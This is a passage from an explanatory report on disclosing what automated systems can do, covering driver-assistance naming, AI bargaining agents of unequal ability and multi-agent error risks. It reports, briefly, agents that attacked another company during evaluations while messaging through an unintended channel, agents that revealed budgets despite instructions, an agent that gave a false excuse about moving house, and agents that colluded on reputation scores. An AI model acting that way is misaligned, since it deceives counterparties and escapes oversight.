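The Department for Transport suggests better displays, monitoring of the driver's attention, and education. George Nasser, who led the Macquarie study, thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to train every time they buy a car with new features, and prefers displays that continuously show the system's status and limits. Nasser's approach seems better for anything that changes during a drive. It also reaches people who borrow a car or buy it used. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) points out that research on new-car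 buyers leaves these people out.

Displays have to be easy to interpret. In a survey of 838 Volvo drivers covered by the UK review, many couldn't tell the symbol for "available but off" from the symbol for "on but not intervening". In a simulator study, 38% of drivers in one group did not know that the system could switch itself off, and missed or misread the signal that it had.

At Level 3, even a clear message can come too late. The UN rules require such systems to give the driver at least 10 seconds to take over. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) report in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* that this is often enough for a driver doing an undemanding task, but that a deeply distracted driver may need longer.

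### What a product name implies

Many people learn a system's name without reading its manual. In 2019, IIHS published a survey in which about 2,000 drivers were given only the names of five driver-assistance systems. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33% for any of the others. Some may have been thinking of what they had heard about Tesla, so the name alone may not explain the gap.

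AAA's *New Research Shows Automaker Marketing May Lead to Overconfidence* (2020) reports that drivers tended to overlook a system's limits when its branding and marketing suggested automation. The finding covers both the name and the information drivers received, so it doesn't show how much changing the name alone would help.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had been misleading, but gave the company time to correct the marketing before any suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". In February 2026, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would avoid suspension. Tesla has challenged the finding in court.

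The UK has chosen to regulate the terms used to market self-driving vehicles in advance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve terms for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and in 2025 the government consulted on protecting terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless". The Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. This could cover a name like "Autopilot" even if that term isn't reserved. According to the Department for Transport, the Act's provisions on self-driving technologies were not yet in effect in March 2026.

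Better names will correct only some misunderstandings. "Adaptive cruise control" is a modest name, but the UK review found that drivers still wrongly believed the system could respond to traffic lights.

### When disclosure backfires

A complete disclosure can be too complicated to read in time. If a car had five lamps to show whether it could cope with rain, darkness, roadworks, hand signals and school buses, the lamps would have 32 possible combinations. A pedestrian would have to work out which lamp mattered while the car was approaching.

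Information about past performance also goes out of date, especially for small companies. To be reasonably sure that its cars crash less than once per million miles, a company needs about 3 million miles without a crash. A newcomer driving 50,000 miles a week would need 60 weeks. If it updated its software every six weeks, it would have made ten updates by then. Regulators can still use the record if they know what each update changed, but a safety score on the side of the car would mostly describe old software.

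Companies have reason to overstate what their machines can do, because customers pay for ability and regulators restrict machines that lack it. Outside checks, like those used to approve aircraft, help discourage this, as do penalties for false reports like the one Cruise gave NHTSA.

Disclosing a weakness can also help people exploit it. If a company announces that its driverless taxis always stop for anyone standing in front of them, someone could use this to trap a passenger. The company could give the details only to regulators, but people on the street would remain exposed until it fixed the problem. If a weakness is serious and strangers can do little about it, restricting the machine is better than relying on a public warning.

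### Four tests for a disclosure

These cases suggest four tests for a disclosure. It should be currently true, readable in time to act on, and hard to fake, and it should improve the receiver's response. The table applies these tests to some of the examples.

| Disclosure | True now | Readable in time | Hard to fake | Useful effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's two red lights | If the crew shows them promptly | Yes, with training | No | Other ships keep clear |
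| Aircraft's "W" code | If the pilot reports faults | Yes, by controllers | Fairly | Controllers choose a safe separation |
| Novice plate | A rough guide to competence | Yes | No | Helps police; effect on other drivers unclear |
| "Full Self-Driving" as a name | No, the driver must supervise | Yes | No | May encourage overreliance |
| Autonomous ship's record | Until the ship or software changes | By inspectors | Fairly | Inspectors can enforce limits |

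Few disclosures pass every test, and improving a disclosure in one way may not improve it in another. For example, the IMO has adopted rules for a new ship communication system that adds authentication, which should make false tracking signals harder to send. If a ship reports that its steering has failed, authentication can confirm which ship sent the message, but not that the report is true.

When a car detects that its sensors are degraded, slowing down may warn pedestrians better than any lamp. They can see the change without learning a code, and the signal is hard to fake because slowing down makes the car less dangerous, even to someone who mistakenly thinks it is yielding.

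## Does the same hazard arise among software agents of unequal ability?

Yes, but the usual harm is a bad deal rather than an injury. A software agent is an AI system that acts for someone through software, for example by buying, negotiating or sending messages. In experiments where such agents bargained for people, the people with weaker agents generally got worse prices. In a trial with real belongings, people with weaker agents showed little sign of noticing their disadvantage.

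### What carries over from the road

Two shoppers can send agents to the same online shop, one running on a large AI model and the other on a small, cheap one. Both agents write fluent messages, so the shop's owner can't tell which is which, much as a pedestrian can't tell what software is driving a car. People can also misjudge what a software agent can do, as they can with a self-driving car. Someone who reads a well-argued message may assume its sender can also do arithmetic, because a person who wrote that well probably could.

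Software agents lack much of what helps people on the road, though. A car that signals by slowing down also becomes less dangerous, but an agent can easily say that it can't pay more than $50 and still be able to pay $60.

A company can also start a thousand copies of a software agent in minutes, all with the same weaknesses. It can retire an agent with a bad record and start another under a new name, which is harder to do with a fleet of taxis.

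The harm is also easier to miss. When a car hits a delivery robot, the harm is usually visible. If an agent pays $54 for something that a better agent would have bought for $50, its owner sees only a completed purchase. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines its title term as the disparities in power and outcomes that may follow from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. Owners who can't detect differences in quality have no reason to switch to a better agent.

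### Strong and weak bargainers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over real products, from electronics to houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. If the agents hadn't agreed after 30 rounds, the negotiation ended without a deal.

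To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared 39 cases in which all seven pairings had reached a deal. The table shows five of the pairings.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Average payment compared with the even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
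| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A weak agent cost sellers much more than buyers. Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but the last column compares sale prices, so the percentage loss of profit must be larger. Suppose an item retails at $100 and costs the seller $75. Increasing the discount from 6.1% to 17.4% lowers the price by 12% but lowers the profit by 60%, from $18.90 to $7.60.

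Some agents also exceeded their budgets. The researchers set some budgets below the wholesale cost, so the only acceptable outcome was no deal. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest models, exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases. The rate was 2.7% for o3, the best bargainer overall, but only 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. The agent that gets the best prices may therefore not be the safest one to trust with money.

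Some buyers' agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite instructions not to. The seller's agent then aimed for that figure.

These simulations involved no real money, and GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025. They show that an agent's ability can change the price, but they are a poor guide to how much people lose in practice.

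### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real goods. In December 2025, each of 69 employees at the AI company had $100 to spend and told the company's model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy. Claude agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without checking back with anyone.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the runs differed or which one would count. The run that counted used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

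Anthropic compared sales of the same items across runs and estimated that an Opus agent sold an item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent and bought one for $2.45 less. These differences were 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates could be somewhat high, because the agents chose their own trades and Opus may have found better opportunities.

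People rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant even-handed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got in the Opus run and 11 preferred what they got in the Haiku run. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage.

That may be right, but the trial was too small to rule out some awareness. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the Opus run for the result to be statistically significant. The ratings also measured satisfaction with the deals, and someone can be happy with a deal while suspecting that their agent is mediocre. But these people had seen the results of all four runs, which no ordinary customer would. If the difference was hard to spot then, it will probably be harder to spot in a real market.

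### Newer models and other kinds of skill

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between newer models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2. The buyer's agent knew how strong demand was, but the seller's agent didn't. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the top tier. A company could block such contracts by having ordinary software check the profit before its agent can accept.

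Capability less reliably predicted who got the larger share of the gains. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. When the top Qwen model sold to other companies' top models, it kept only 27% of the gains. A seller could not have foreseen this from a general ranking of models, just as a pedestrian can't judge how well a car drives from its automation level.

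Other tests also suggest that bargaining skill can't be measured on a single scale. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could accurately model what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get better deals. Opening offers heavily influenced the final agreements. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that agents with a warmer style did better in a competition between AI negotiators.

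It is less clear how much good instructions can make up for a weak agent. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books on employees' behalf, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. But Liang and Xu found that the patience they assigned to each side explained 90% of the variation their design produced in how the two sides divided the gains. These results are compatible, because an instruction to bargain hard may change little except an agent's tone, whereas a stated cost of delay changes which offers are worth accepting.

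An agent also has to know what its user wants. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a duplicate of the snowboard he already owned. In Project Swap, after a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but random guessing would agree on 50%. It attributes most of the market's shortcomings to missing information about people rather than to poor trading.

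Agents can fail at simpler tasks too. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that shopping agents failed nearly half the time in a test by the payments company Visa. Gemini and Muse agents scored highest.

### How one agent's error spreads

Errors can grow as agents pass work to one another, much as a small slowdown can grow from car to car in a line of traffic on adaptive cruise control. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), describes these agents' abilities as "spiky" because an agent may solve expert coding problems but fail to make a basic web page.

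An invented factory illustrates the danger. A forecasting agent analyses the market well but misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. Each later agent does its own job competently with a figure ten times too large, which a human colleague would be more likely to question.

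Adding agents to check each other's work helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five agents each miss 10% of fraudulent payments. If their errors are independent, all five will miss only one fraud in 100,000. If they run on the same model and miss the same frauds, all five will miss one in ten, and their agreement will make the result look trustworthy. Reid and colleagues add that agents tend to go along with a confident claim, so they can come to agree on an error that none of them had good grounds to believe.

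Errors are harder to catch when the agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a coffee order with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent processes the message correctly by its own company's conventions. Afterwards, each company has only its own records, so both may be unable to reconstruct what went wrong.

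Within one company, managers can impose a common format, test all the agents together and shut them down if necessary. Companies that share a marketplace need an agreement to do the same. On the open internet, there may be nobody with the authority to require any of this. Reid and colleagues also warn that a more capable agent is better able to find a flaw in another company's agent and build a strategy to exploit it.

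This is mostly a problem for the future. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Agents that dealt with outsiders usually had narrow tasks and strict limits.

Agents have already influenced each other in at least one serious incident. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson describes OpenAI agents that attacked another company, Hugging Face, during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents left messages for one another through a channel not intended for messages. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it.

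Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off its monitoring for these evaluations. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can reinforce each other's misconduct, but it doesn't show how easily they would get a well-behaved agent to join in.

### Why better agents won't always make better deals

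Bargaining can fail even between very capable agents when each side has private information and a reason to hide it (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*).

Suppose an item costs the seller $40, and the seller's agent estimates that the buyer is equally likely to value it at $60 or at $100. If the agent charges $60, it makes a sale either way and earns $20. If it charges $100, it earns $60 half the time, or $30 on average, so it sets the price at $100. Half the time there is no sale, even though both sides would have gained from any price between $40 and $60. A more capable agent would make the same calculation and set the same price.

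The buyer's agent could claim that the item is worth only $60 to its user, but it would have a reason to claim this whether or not it was true. Unequal ability may make the problem worse. Hammond and colleagues note that differences in size and training data may make it easier for one model to deceive another. They suggest giving agents ways to reveal information that the other side can verify.

Verification can pressure every company to disclose how well its agent performs. Suppose three companies' agents complete 95%, 80% and 60% of orders correctly, and customers who can't tell them apart expect the average, about 78%. The company with the best agent gains by proving its record. Customers then expect 70% from the other two, so the company with the 80% agent gains by proving its record too. That lets customers infer that the remaining agent is the worst. This works only if proof is cheap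 and reliable, and if customers know that every company could have provided it.

### Who checks a claimed ability

Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, companies can already publish a standard "agent card", a file that lists an agent's skills, its address and how to connect to it. The company writes the card itself, so the card is not independent evidence of the agent's ability. A digital signature can prove who published the card, but not that the agent can do what the card lists.

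An agent identifier is a lasting label that links an agent to whoever is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues say reputation systems depend on such labels, because without them an agent can return under a new identity. Payment companies have also begun to identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. This identification shows that the cardholder authorised the agent, but not that the agent shops well.

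An agent's good reputation may be fake, because one operator could register four identities and use three of them to praise the fourth. Reid and colleagues describe early work on a shared registry that would score agents on accuracy and timeliness, and warn that the agents whose reports feed into the scores could also collude to distort them.

Some public indexes of AI agents are directories in which agents register themselves, while others, such as the AI Agent Index, are catalogues that researchers compile. A catalogue can show when a developer has published nothing about safety, but if its entries rely on what developers publish, it can't show that their claims are true.

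Somebody therefore has to test the agents, which should be much easier than testing cars. To be reasonably sure that an agent gets at least 99% of purchases right, a tester needs to see about 300 purchases in a row without a mistake, which might take an afternoon in a simulated shop. But the developer can change the underlying model the next day, and an agent that buys televisions reliably may still negotiate a lease badly.

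It also matters who does the testing. Visa's experiment is a useful start, but Visa has a commercial interest in the field because it sells payment services for agents. A marketplace could require independent tests for entry, but Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, nobody can compel disclosure and others can rarely verify it.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies for inequality between agents. One is to issue credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. Liang and Xu's results suggest this would be difficult, because a credential based on general capability would match the top Qwen model with other top models, but the Qwen model would still do badly as a seller.

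The other remedy is to give everyone access to a decent basic agent. This looks more promising, since models above the lowest tier almost never accepted contracts that lost money. It wouldn't remove smaller disadvantages like those in Project Deal, but marketplaces could help people spot these by showing what others paid for similar items.

Disclosing an agent's weaknesses to a marketplace is safer than disclosing them to the other side in a negotiation, because that side could exploit them just as sellers' agents exploited the revealed budgets.

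### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

The EU's AI Act addresses the simpler question of whether the other party is an AI at all. Article 50 requires companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026.

Like a marker lamp, such a notice doesn't show how competent the machine is or whose interests it serves. The duty protects only people, so it doesn't require one company's agent to identify itself to another's.

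An exchange in Project Deal shows why people might need such a rule. One agent explained a late reply by writing that it had been busy moving into a new place. Everyone in that market knew AI agents were writing the messages, but a stranger might have believed the excuse.

However, telling people that they are dealing with a bot can make them less cooperative. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a human or a bot. They told some players the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot, and it didn't return as they gained experience of the bot's cooperative play.

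Later experiments suggest that this cost depends on the setting. In money games run by Karpus and colleagues, for example, it was much larger in the United States than in Japan.

*Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) reports another test in which pairs of players competed for a prize over 30 rounds. Both players came out ahead in 14.9% of human pairs but in only 5.1% of pairs that included an AI agent. Some human pairs settled into taking turns winning at low prices, but pairs with an agent seldom did.

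Disclosure may not have caused that difference. The agents had learned from 206 human pairs, and both players came out ahead in only 28 of them. That was too few for the agents to learn to take turns, so people who didn't expect them to cooperate may have been right.

Disclosing that an agent is a machine can make people refuse to cooperate with it, which hurts both sides if the agent is reliable but protects people if it is a poor partner. A label that reads only "AI" doesn't help people judge which kind of agent they are dealing with. The label might discourage cooperation less if it also named a company that had to honour the agent's promises.
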